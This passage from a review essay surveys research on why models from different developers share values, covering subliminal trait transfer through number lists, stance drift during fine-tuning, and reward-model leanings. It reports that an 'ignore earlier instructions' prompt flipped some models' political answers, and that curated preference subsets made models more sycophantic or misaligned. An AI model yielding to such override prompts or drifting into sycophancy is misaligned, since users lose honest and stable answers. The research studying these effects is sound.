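| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |

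OLMo's result matters most here because its students absorbed at least as much as those built on Llama 3.2 3B, even though OLMo comes from a different developer than the teacher's base and Meta made Llama 3.2 3B partly by pruning that base. The Qwen students absorbed much less, about 2 percent of their teachers' gap on the covered questions. They did copy their teachers in other ways. Their average GSM8K score fell from 69 to 30 percent as they learned from a teacher worse at mathematics than they were.

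Each figure averages 45 comparisons, and the average gap was positive for every training path, test and pair of groups. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern, although a gap of 1 or 1.5 points is a weak basis for conclusions. A more serious worry is that a student could copy its teacher's habit of choosing certain numbers and then appear to have opinions on a numbered survey. On WinoGrande, where the answer is "1" or "2", two opposed teachers could differ by 65 percentage points in how often they said "1". Liu and colleagues reply that preferences also passed through MMLU, which uses letters, and through GSM8K, which uses written solutions. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the survey was still numbered and solutions to mathematics problems contain many numbers.

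Even if taken at face value, these effects are much too small to explain why models from different companies agree so closely, because a student model that takes on 2 to 9 percent of its teacher's lean will mostly keep its own.

### Subliminal learning

The best-known experiments on hidden transmission appear in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025), since published in *Nature*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual procedure. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that isn't just numbers in the right format. They then train a student model on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names the cat more often than it did before training.

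Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in several of OpenAI's models and less reliably in an open Qwen model. The effect was mostly absent when the teacher and student had different base models. Their explanation is that training on a teacher's outputs makes a student with the same starting weights more like the teacher in general, not only on the task in the data.

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this can happen. Suppose its tendency to write high numbers is $2a+b$ and its preference for cats is $a$. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises $a$ by 0.1, which also raises its number tendency by 0.2. The student trains only to match the teacher's numbers. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so it raises $a$ by 0.08 and $b$ by 0.04. That closes the gap in the numbers and gives the student 80 percent of the teacher's added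 preference for cats. A different student model might have a number tendency of $-2a+b$. Matching the same numbers would then lower $a$ by 0.08 and reduce its preference for cats.

The general argument is short. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in the teacher's weights, and let the matrix $J$ hold the effect of each weight on each output. The teacher's outputs change by about $J\Delta$. If the student minimizes the squared difference from those outputs, its first training step of size $\eta$ changes its weights by $\delta=\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, and so

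$$\Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. This guarantee doesn't apply to a student with a different base model, because its $J$ is different.

Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depends heavily on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and that it disappeared when they trained every weight. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a Qwen student named the wolf in 9 percent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50 percent when given the same opening instruction as in training, but in only 13 percent when given none. They saw no effect in Llama 3.1.

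### How far hidden signals travel between models

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested which aspects of being "the same model" matter. They used small base models that differ in only one or two respects, such as random starting weights or the order of pretraining text. They trained thousands of students on filtered number lists, with many settings, and counted a success when a student showed a stronger preference for the target animal than every comparable control student.

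| Teacher and student | Success rate | Median gain among successes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

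Transfer was more common than chance in every row, so hidden signals don't strictly require a shared base. But the gains between different models are small, and they are medians of the successes alone, so they overstate the typical result. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when training all the weights, which contradicts the claim that it is only an artifact of LoRA.

Numbers can carry a preference between models, and part of the signal can be simply how often the teacher uses each number. New lists that copied only these frequencies, with every number drawn independently of the others, kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer within the same model for Pythia and 5 to 36 percent for OLMo.

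Other tests between families have mostly found little or nothing:

- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, and the Llama student in a few percent, up from none in 1,000.
- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried three animals between OLMo and Qwen, in both directions, and found no transfer. Qwen students of a dog-loving OLMo teacher named the dog less often than before, 5 percent of the time instead of 10.
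- *Beyond Owls* (2026) used a teacher that had learned to count letters in words. Its answers to unrelated requests made a student built on the same model 17 percentage points better at counting letters, but left a Nemotron student where it was.

In distillation from probabilities, by contrast, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that a preference transferred this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and among their small Pythia models, a shared base gave no consistent advantage. The probabilities partly reveal the preference, because the teacher gives a higher probability to words such as "bear" even where the text contains no bears. Removing animal names from the calculation cut the transfer sharply. Companies can use this method with their own models, but a company that copies a rival's closed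 model usually gets only the text.

### What separates copying from hidden transmission

If a teacher model writes that it would pick a cat because cats are good company, the preference is part of the text's meaning, and student models from different families understand English well enough to learn it. In a list of numbers, the preference is only a by-product of the teacher's particular weights, so a student with other weights will usually learn the numbers and little else. We can tell the two cases apart by training a student from another family on the same text. If it picks up the trait about as strongly as a student with the teacher's base model, the trait is passing through the text's meaning.

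Ordinary prose can fall between these cases. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a method that finds hidden leanings in an existing preference dataset. The researchers wrote an instruction $s$ telling a model to be, for example, sycophantic. For each prompt $x$ in the data, with its preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, they calculated how much that instruction strengthens the model's own preference for $y^+$:

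$$w=\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x,s)}{p(y^-\mid x,s)}-\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p(y^-\mid x)}$$

They applied this to the preference data of Tülu 2.5, an earlier release in the Tülu series, and used these scores to select subsets. They then trained five chat models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo, on each subset with DPO. Depending on the subset, all five became more sycophantic or more misaligned than they did after training on a random part of the data.

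This is closer to how developers might share values without noticing. The trait reached models with different bases even though nobody wrote new examples or changed the old ones. The researchers had to search for the right subset, so the result shows that filtering can push models in a particular direction, not that the full dataset does. A developer that keeps only the pairs a reward model scores highly is also selecting a subset, and two developers that use the same reward model may select for the same leaning.

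Hidden signals in numbers or exam answers are more likely to strengthen the resemblance between models that share a base, because they transfer best between such models. Agreement between different companies' models more plausibly comes from many developers training their models to imitate text in which ChatGPT or another assistant openly weighs a user's options, declines a request or gives both sides of a political question.

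## Following models through training: when the agreement appears

If chat models agree because developers trained them on answers from the same assistants, a model's stances should change when that training begins. If the agreement comes from pretraining, the base models should already show it. Researchers can check by asking the same questions of checkpoints saved at different points in training. Most of these studies follow one model at a time, so they give better evidence of when its answers change than of whether it becomes more like other models.

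### Fine-tuning sets a stance early

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues followed four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. They picked 550 questions from PRISM, a collection of prompts that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots. The questions covered 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty, with 50 on each. One was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each checkpoint answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

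The researchers describe each change with two numbers. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability between two points in training. Drift time is the fraction of the training steps it takes for that probability to come close to its highest or lowest value. If the average probability of supporting immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.50 in the first 600 of 6,000 steps, the drift magnitude is 0.20 and the drift time is 0.10.

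The researchers fine-tuned each base model separately on WildChat and Alpaca, two datasets built from OpenAI models' answers. On WildChat, the probability that the smaller Llama model gave a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. They saved checkpoints only about every 8 percent of training, so the change may have come even sooner. On Alpaca, the same model's probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15. The smaller Qwen model also became mostly neutral on WildChat and more supportive on Alpaca.

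Base models often fail to answer questions at all, so part of the change during SFT may just be the model learning to answer. But the same base model gives different answers after training on different datasets, which the stances in those datasets can explain and learning to answer can't. Among the examples that resembled the test questions, 72 percent of those in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

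However, Bhatia and colleagues looked at 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62 percent were refusals rather than balanced answers. Two models trained on such data could agree on abortion because both decline to discuss it, without sharing a position.

### Preference data with little to prefer

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's early human comparisons. They used DPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO, the classic algorithm for RLHF) and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. They conclude that this stage changes values little or not at all.

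That is true of some results but not all. With UltraFeedback, support for abortion rose by 5 to 11 percentage points, depending on the method. Support for climate action rose by 1 point with DPO, 20 with PPO and 27 with SimPO. The last two increases are larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration. Neutrality also fell in all nine combinations of three methods and three topics, by 5 to 24 points. UltraFeedback seems to make models somewhat more likely to take a side.

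The researchers argue that the changes are small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually express nearly the same values and differ more in tone, length or style. If both answers to a question about immigration are balanced and one is better organized, the model learns nothing about immigration from comparing them.

To test this, the researchers had a Qwen chat model write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it for each of 9,453 prompts. They trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows how many percentage points the preferred stance rose by in the smaller Llama model.

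| Method | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| DPO | 53 | 46 | 84 | 90 |
| SimPO | 15 | 2 | 43 | 0 |

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences between rows to the methods. PPO, for example, penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. But they also used a learning rate for DPO 20 times that of the other two methods, which could account for much of the gap.

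The comparison within DPO is more useful because the method and learning rate were the same. Support for abortion rose by 84 points with the new data and by 7 with UltraFeedback. So preference training can overturn a stance, but it needs pairs of answers that disagree. Imitation data is therefore a more likely source of shared values than standard preference data, at least among open models. The companies' private preference data could contain pairs that disagree much more sharply, especially on safety.

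Imitation can also pass on another company's preference training. GPT-3.5 refused some questions partly because OpenAI had trained it on human preferences, and WildChat contains examples of those refusals. A developer that uses WildChat for SFT can therefore train its model on behavior shaped by OpenAI's raters without using any preference data of its own.

### How long an early lean lasts

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports similar evidence from much larger models. The company's interpretability team took pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them only the SFT stage. The resulting models were very similar to the released ones in how often they refused harmless requests, answered harmful ones, cheated on a programming task or made the wrong choice in an ethical test. The team warns against assuming the same of other model families.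 The experiment also can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, because every model had both.

Even if SFT has a strong effect, a few visible examples may not be responsible for it. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, from the same Google DeepMind team, reports that removing the examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. A developer that deletes every openly political answer from its SFT data might therefore still get a model with the teacher's politics.

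In experiments with Democratic and Republican survey answers, Liu and colleagues found that a model's early political lean lasted best when the model had learned it through both SFT and DPO before a final stage of reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 go through these stages in the same order, though their final stage mostly rewards correct answers.

The early stage also affected how easily a prompt could change the answers. Liu and colleagues told models to ignore earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. Models that leaned Democratic after both their first and last stages switched their answers on 14 percent of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer. Models that were balanced after SFT and leaned Democratic only later switched on 39 percent. Two models with the same questionnaire score can therefore respond differently to a persistent user.

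### Less variety, and less like people

Post-training changes more than a model's stance. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked how varied a model's answers were. They used the 7B version of OLMo 3, whose developer has released checkpoints from several training routes that start from the same base. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they collected 16 answers and measured the average embedding distance between them.

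| Route from the base | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning model) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (ordinary assistant) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The Think model learned from the worked answers of two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and nearly all of its loss of variety came at that stage. The Instruct model's data came from more sources, including three generations of GPT, and it lost variety over two stages. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determines when variety disappears. The comparison is imperfect because the developer began the Instruct model's SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, so training on the Instruct data restored some variety that earlier training had removed.

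The high figure for RL-Zero suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily narrow a model's answers. But most of RL-Zero's rewards were for mathematics, code and following precise instructions. A reward model that favors certain prose styles or political views might have a different effect.

On prompts from PRISM, the Think model lost 78 percent of the base model's variety, so the narrowing extends to questions about values. Losing some of that variety didn't hurt users. In creative writing, for example, a judge model chose the finished models' stories over the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. Also, less variety in one model's answers doesn't necessarily mean that they agree with other models' answers.

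A second change appears across model families. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with people. The researchers assembled transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. In one experiment, people judged whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were English words. The researchers gave each model the transcripts and recorded the probability it assigned to what the person did next.

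Their score is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is that probability, so a lower score means a closer match. If a base model gives a person's response a probability of 60 percent and the chat model gives it 50 percent, their scores are 0.51 and 0.69. Base models matched people better in almost every comparison. Their average advantage was 0.11 standard deviations over chat models and 0.14 over reasoning models, which is small by the usual conventions, but it has grown. In the Qwen line, the advantage over chat models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

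Greater certainty does not fully explain the change, because models' top choices also matched people's responses less often after post-training. If models had only become surer of the answers they already favoured, their top choices would have matched as often as before. Extra training does not always have this effect. Centaur, a model that researchers fine-tuned on human responses, matched people better than its base model did, even on new tasks. The poorer match must therefore come from what developers usually train models to do.

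Binz and colleagues measured each model's distance from people, not the distance between models. Two models that both come very close to people must also be close to each other, but two that move away may go in the same direction or in different ones. The experiments also concern language, memory and risky choices more than values. Still, developers of three separate model families changed their models in a way that made them worse at predicting people, which we would not expect if shared values came purely from human consensus.

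### The argument for pretraining

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* makes the best-developed case that sameness starts before post-training. The researchers gave checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 the 100 open-ended requests from the *Artificial Hivemind* study. Each checkpoint answered each request 50 times, and the researchers measured how similar those 50 answers were to one another.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
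|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

They conclude that most of the sameness is present after SFT, before any preference training, but this conclusion depends on the baseline. If Schaeffer and colleagues' figure of 0.70 to 0.72 for answers with different ideas applies to these models, the OLMo models were already repeating ideas after SFT, while the Tülu models were barely doing so and most of their repetition came from DPO. DPO can thus narrow the ideas in a model's answers even if, as with UltraFeedback, it hardly changes the model's stance on abortion.

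The researchers then asked whether SFT creates favourite answers or reveals ones the base already had. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors in the form "X is a Y". None of the metaphors was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the comparisons the researchers expected for them. The model still had clear favourites for most topics. It usually compared time to a river, as most released chat models do, and nostalgia to a photograph.

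Next, they added one metaphor for each topic. When this was the comparison the model already used most, its share of the answers rose from an average of 39 percent to 69 percent. When it was the sixth most common comparison, its share reached only 1 to 12 percent. When it was an odd comparison to food, the model did not use it. After training on "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", the model never called time a sandwich and chose a river 48 percent of the time, even though it had gone through the data about 14 times.

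Finally, the researchers tested three base models with no fine-tuning. They gave each one an opening that an assistant might write, beginning "Sure! Happy to help" and ending partway through a metaphor. The table lists each model's most common completion.

| Base model | Time | Nostalgia | Doubt | Language | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | river, 87% | time machine, 30% | shadow, 51% | bridge, 21% | light, 33% |
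| OLMo 3 7B | thief, 85% | blanket, 31% | shadow, 30% | bridge, 56% | candle, 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | thief, 76% | ghost, 16% | shadow, 37% | bridge, 43% | lighthouse, 34% |

All three favour "shadow" for doubt and "bridge" for language, and their favourites for hope are all sources of light. This is evidence for the cross-family claim, because the three companies pretrained their models separately. The English language may explain some of this agreement, since "a shadow of a doubt" is a stock phrase.

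### Revealing a favourite or choosing one

The same table contains evidence against the argument. Llama's base model usually compares time to a river, and OLMo's usually compares it to a thief. At the table's percentages, one answer from each would match at most 24 percent of the time. Yet in the paper's sample answers, every Tülu and OLMo checkpoint compares time to a river, including all three from OLMo 3 7B. If those three checkpoints still compared time to a thief 85 percent of the time, the chance of three river answers would be at most 0.3 percent.

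So post-training probably changed OLMo's favourite from the thief to the river, which other chat models also favour. We would expect this if shared training data or rewards cause the agreement. If post-training only sharpened each base model's own preferences, OLMo should have kept the thief. The river could have come from the GPT answers in OLMo's SFT data, though nobody has traced it.

One objection is that a base model's most common answer depends on the prompt. When the researchers first showed the Llama base model three well-known metaphors, it compared time to a river in 82 percent of its answers. With less conventional examples, it did so in 27 percent. OLMo's base model may therefore be able to produce both the river and the thief metaphors, with training or prompting determining which one it gives. A reasonable middle position, similar to what the researchers suggest, is that pretraining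 supplies a short list of likely answers and post-training selects one.

Training Llama on the format may also have affected its choice of metaphors. Claude wrote the 30 example metaphors, and after training on them, Llama's most common metaphor differed from the base model's for three of the five topics. For language, it changed from "bridge" to "map". Exposure to Claude's style might have caused these differences, but so might the change of prompt.

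SFT can also introduce a new idea. The model learned the sandwich metaphor when the researchers repeated it five to seven times in a dataset of roughly 1,000 examples, or about 0.5 to 0.7 percent of the data. It is unknown whether the number of repeats or their share of the data matters, but real datasets can easily repeat an idea thousands of times, as with the stories of Elias and the lighthouse.

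The evidence is also narrow, covering five topics and fine-tuning runs that all used one base model. Above all, metaphors are different from values. A model may have a strong habit of calling doubt a shadow but no settled answer on immigration, in which case SFT would change the answer much more easily than the metaphor. Bhatia and colleagues' results fit that possibility, because their models' stances followed the dataset closely.

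### Political leanings before post-training

Ceron and colleagues looked for political stances in both the training text and the models. They scored each pretraining corpus on eight issues, such as migration and environmental protection, by comparing how many documents supported and opposed a policy. Although the corpora behind OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia don't overlap, their scores correlated at 0.96 on average. They then asked the models to respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as its later checkpoints on these issues, though more weakly.

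This is better evidence for the cross-family claim than the metaphors are, because it concerns opinions. It is also consistent with post-training strengthening those opinions. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 2 to 1 in the pretraining corpora and by more than 6 to 1 in OLMo 3's SFT data. On five of the eight issues, the SFT data had a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining text.

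The correlations can't show which stage caused a model's opinions. The base model's stances correlated at about 0.91 with its pretraining text, and the SFT model's at 0.96 with the SFT data. But all the datasets lean in the same direction, so a model would correlate highly with any of them, including ones it was never trained on. The correlations also cover only eight issues, and the scores are not centred.

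Other traits seem to form later. Finished models give in to a user's opinion on some questions more than on others, and *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found almost no sign of this pattern in pretraining checkpoints.

### Chatbot text in pretraining data

A preference already present in a base model may still have come from a chatbot. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and people have since posted its answers on web pages, including some that DeepSeek collected for pretraining. In 2025, Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude 4 sometimes produced text resembling the published transcripts of an experiment on an older Claude model.

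Suppose that ChatGPT's raters liked balanced answers about immigration, users posted thousands of those answers online, and three other companies later collected the pages for pretraining. Those companies' base models would tend to give balanced answers about immigration before the companies did any post-training. A researcher comparing checkpoints would take this as evidence that the tendency came from pretraining, although its original cause was OpenAI's post-training of ChatGPT a few years earlier.

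The metaphor experiment is open to this problem because all three of its base models came out more than a year after ChatGPT. The opening "Sure! Happy to help" may make it worse. On the recent web, text that follows such a phrase was quite likely written by a chatbot, so the prompt could steer a base model towards the assistant text in its training data. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* notes that Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other bases to give repetitive answers, possibly because its pretraining data contained more assistant-like text. But the Llama base also favoured the river after a plain list of metaphors, so the phrase is not necessary for that result.

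For politics, researchers can avoid this problem by using the Pile, the corpus behind Pythia, which dates from 2020 and so contains no text from ChatGPT. Ceron and colleagues found that its documents lean in the same direction as those in the newer corpora on all eight issues. Chatbots therefore did not create the political slant of web text, though they may have added to it. The Pythia model itself is less informative. It gave many invalid answers, had no statistically significant stance on four issues, and slightly favoured restrictions on migration, unlike the other models. Giving Pythia the unfinished metaphors would be an easy way to test whether a base model prefers "shadow" and "bridge" even when its training data contains no chatbot answers.

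## Experiments that separate the base model from the post-training

Cross-tuning, which trains several base models on the same data, can show whether different base models end up with the same answers after the same training. Following one model through training shows only when its answers change. The best-known cross-tuning experiment found that a shared base makes models more alike than shared training data does. But it measured errors of judgment, not values, and a much larger study found that models built on one base can respond very differently when a user disagrees with them.

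### Two base models crossed with two datasets

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested models for 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors that psychologists have found in human judgment. One is the framing effect, in which a medical treatment sounds better to people told that 90 percent of patients survive than to people told that 10 percent die, though both mean the same thing.

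Most of the tests present a decision in two versions that should get the same answer. In one test, a quality manager decides how much of the testing equipment to give to a new procedure. The neutral version asks only for the share. The other version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74 percent, a number with no bearing on the decision. A model that chooses a higher share after reading that number shows anchoring. Each bias gets a score from −1 to 1, which is positive if the model shifts in the direction typical of people and zero if the extra text makes no difference.

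The base models were OLMo 7B and T5 11B, an older model from Google. The datasets were Tulu-2, which is mostly conversations with an assistant, and Flan, which presents more than 1,000 language tasks as single questions with answers. The researchers trained every combination three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. The table shows three of the biases, averaged over the three runs.

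| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect depends almost entirely on the base model, as does belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, depends instead on the post-training dataset.

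To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a profile. They sorted the profiles into two groups by base model, then sorted them again by dataset, and judged each sorting by its silhouette score. For one model, let $a$ be its average distance from the other models in its group, and $b$ its average distance from the models in the other group. Its silhouette is

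$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score for the whole sorting is the average of the individual models' scores. A score near 1 means the two groups are tight and far apart, while a score of 0 means models are no closer to their own group than to the other.

| Sorting | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
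| By dataset | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| At random | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Putting the average distances for the first row into the formula gives $(1.327-1.183)/1.327\approx 0.11$, close to the reported score. So models with the same base were about 11 percent closer to each other than models with different bases, while a shared dataset brought models only about 4 percent closer. The averages also test the sibling claim directly, since they imply that two models sharing only a base were about 7 percent closer than two models sharing only a dataset.

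That supports the claim, but by a small margin. Sorting these profiles by base model gave a higher silhouette than at least 95 percent of random sortings, so the effect of the base is unlikely to be chance. Sorting them by dataset did not pass that test. But the twelve new models are not as clearly split into two kinds as a phrase like "biases originate in pretraining" might suggest.

Random noise accounts for some of the low silhouette scores. The researchers trained two T5 models on Flan, changing only the random seed, and the models scored −0.08 and 0.67 for favouring members of one's own group. On 12 of the 32 biases, all four combinations had averages that the researchers would treat as no different from zero, so those biases can't help sort the models. Less noise would probably raise the silhouette score for the base model, and perhaps the one for the dataset.

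The dataset mattered more when Itzhak and colleagues compared models on thousands of individual scenarios instead of 32 averages. The silhouette score was 0.066 when models were grouped by base and 0.034 when they were grouped by dataset, both higher than chance would explain. The ratio between the scores fell from almost four to about two. A model's average susceptibility to framing may come mostly from its base, even if the dataset has more influence on which decisions framing affects than on the average.

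### What else a shared base can bring with it

In this experiment, models with a common base also had the same architecture and training settings. T5 processes the prompt with one part of its network and generates the answer with another, whereas OLMo, like most current chat models, uses a single network for both. The researchers also used different batch sizes and numbers of training steps for the two bases. Some of the resemblance among the T5 models may therefore come from their shared architecture and settings rather than from T5's pretraining text.

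A replication avoids part of this problem. Itzhak and colleagues ran the tests on six models that other groups had made by training all the weights of Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, whereas the main experiment had used LoRA. For individual scenarios, the silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by dataset.

The result agrees with the main experiment, but it is based on only six models. There are ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect split would come up by chance one time in ten. All three Mistral models came from the same source, and none of the Llama models did, so sorting the models by base also sorted them by who had trained them. Tulu-2 also includes many conversations from ShareGPT, and this overlap between the datasets would make a dataset effect harder to see.

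Values also probably don't behave like cognitive biases. A typical instruction dataset contains thousands of polite refusals and balanced answers about politics, but few examples that would teach a model to ignore an irrelevant 74 percent. Training can hardly change a trait that the examples don't show. Every example does show style, which may be why training on the same dialogues made two base models so hard to tell apart in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. Opinions are probably closer to style than to anchoring in this respect, since both Bhatia and colleagues and Liu and colleagues changed models' answers to political questions by changing the dataset.

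The cross-tuned models also had no preference optimization or reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how much of the base model's influence remains after full post-training.

### Agency and communion in reward models

Christian and colleagues studied something closer to values in the reward models that developers use for preference training. They wanted to know whether the split between "Freedom" and "Love" was limited to one pair of reward models or common to all those built on Llama and Gemma. They had ten leading open reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, score single words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing ever and half for the worst.

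The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad concerns. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "capability". Communion covers relationships, with words such as "friends" and "love". As answers about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The differences reversed for the worst thing, which makes it unlikely that each family gives high scores to certain words whatever the question.

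Some of the other differences may have more to do with vocabulary than with values. On another dictionary, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher and the Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher, but they did so for both the best and the worst thing.

The agency and communion differences are medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations, and the two model families still overlap considerably. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3. Both families therefore rank relationships first, which a raw comparison would emphasize. A centred comparison would emphasize that the Llama-based models rank freedom higher than the Gemma-based models do.

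Developers usually build these reward models on finished chat models from Meta or Google, so the difference could come from each company's post-training. Christian and colleagues checked this by looking at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 of the words. They found the same difference in the pretrained versions, which is good evidence that it existed before post-training.

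They also looked for the words that most distinguish the two families' chat models. The formula for ideal reward training lets us treat any model as a reward-trained version of another, with a reward that depends on the ratio of their probabilities. But that ratio can be huge for words that neither model would ever say. The researchers therefore weighted it by how likely the word is:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q-\log p)$$

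Here $p$ is the probability of a word in a Gemma model and $q$ its probability in a Llama model. If the probability of "Freedom" rises from 5 to 40 percent, its score is about 0.47. A word that goes from one in a million to one in 100,000 has a larger ratio but a score of almost zero. When the models had to name the greatest thing ever in one word, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models. The gap mostly grew with model size, so larger models don't always become more alike, at least on this task.

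### What the same preference data does to two bases

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. On Skywork's dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed constant.

The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "accuracy". Shared preference data therefore moved two different starting models towards the same ranking, as the shared-reward explanation predicts, but the rankings did not fully converge.

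More data narrowed the gap. In tests on subsets of another dataset, ranging from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took around 100,000 comparisons to close most of it. Which dataset the comparisons came from made little difference. But the 100,000 figure applies to one pair of models and one pair of values, and a third model family did not fit the pattern. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. Its gap with the others did not narrow on Skywork's data and remained after about 100,000 comparisons from the larger dataset.

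Another developer's reward models still showed a large gap between Gemma and Llama after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. That developer used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, and the method may also have preserved the model's leanings. The training method could matter as much here as the amount of data.

The narrowing of the gap between Gemma and Llama is at least as important for explaining agreement between companies' models as the gap that remains. Shared data seems to have had much less effect on Qwen.

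One base model could also influence several model families through a reward model. Suppose a company builds a reward model on Llama and publishes it, and other developers use it to train chat models from Qwen and Mistral bases. If the reward model favours freedom over love, both chat models could move in that direction. They might then express similar values because of leanings from Llama's pretraining, even though their own bases differ.

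### Kindness and honesty in eight training runs

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, crossed base models with preference data and measured how the resulting models trade off honesty against kindness. In their test, someone bakes a cake and asks an expert how it tastes. The prompt gives the expert's honest opinion, from one to five stars, and the model chooses what the expert would say from eight options. If the cake gets one star, the expert could be honest and say "terrible" or be kind and say "amazing", but people who want to be both often choose something indirect, such as "not amazing".

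To turn these choices into weights on values, the researchers used a model of polite speech from psychology. It assumes that a speaker is more likely to choose a reply with a higher total utility:

$$U=\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}$$

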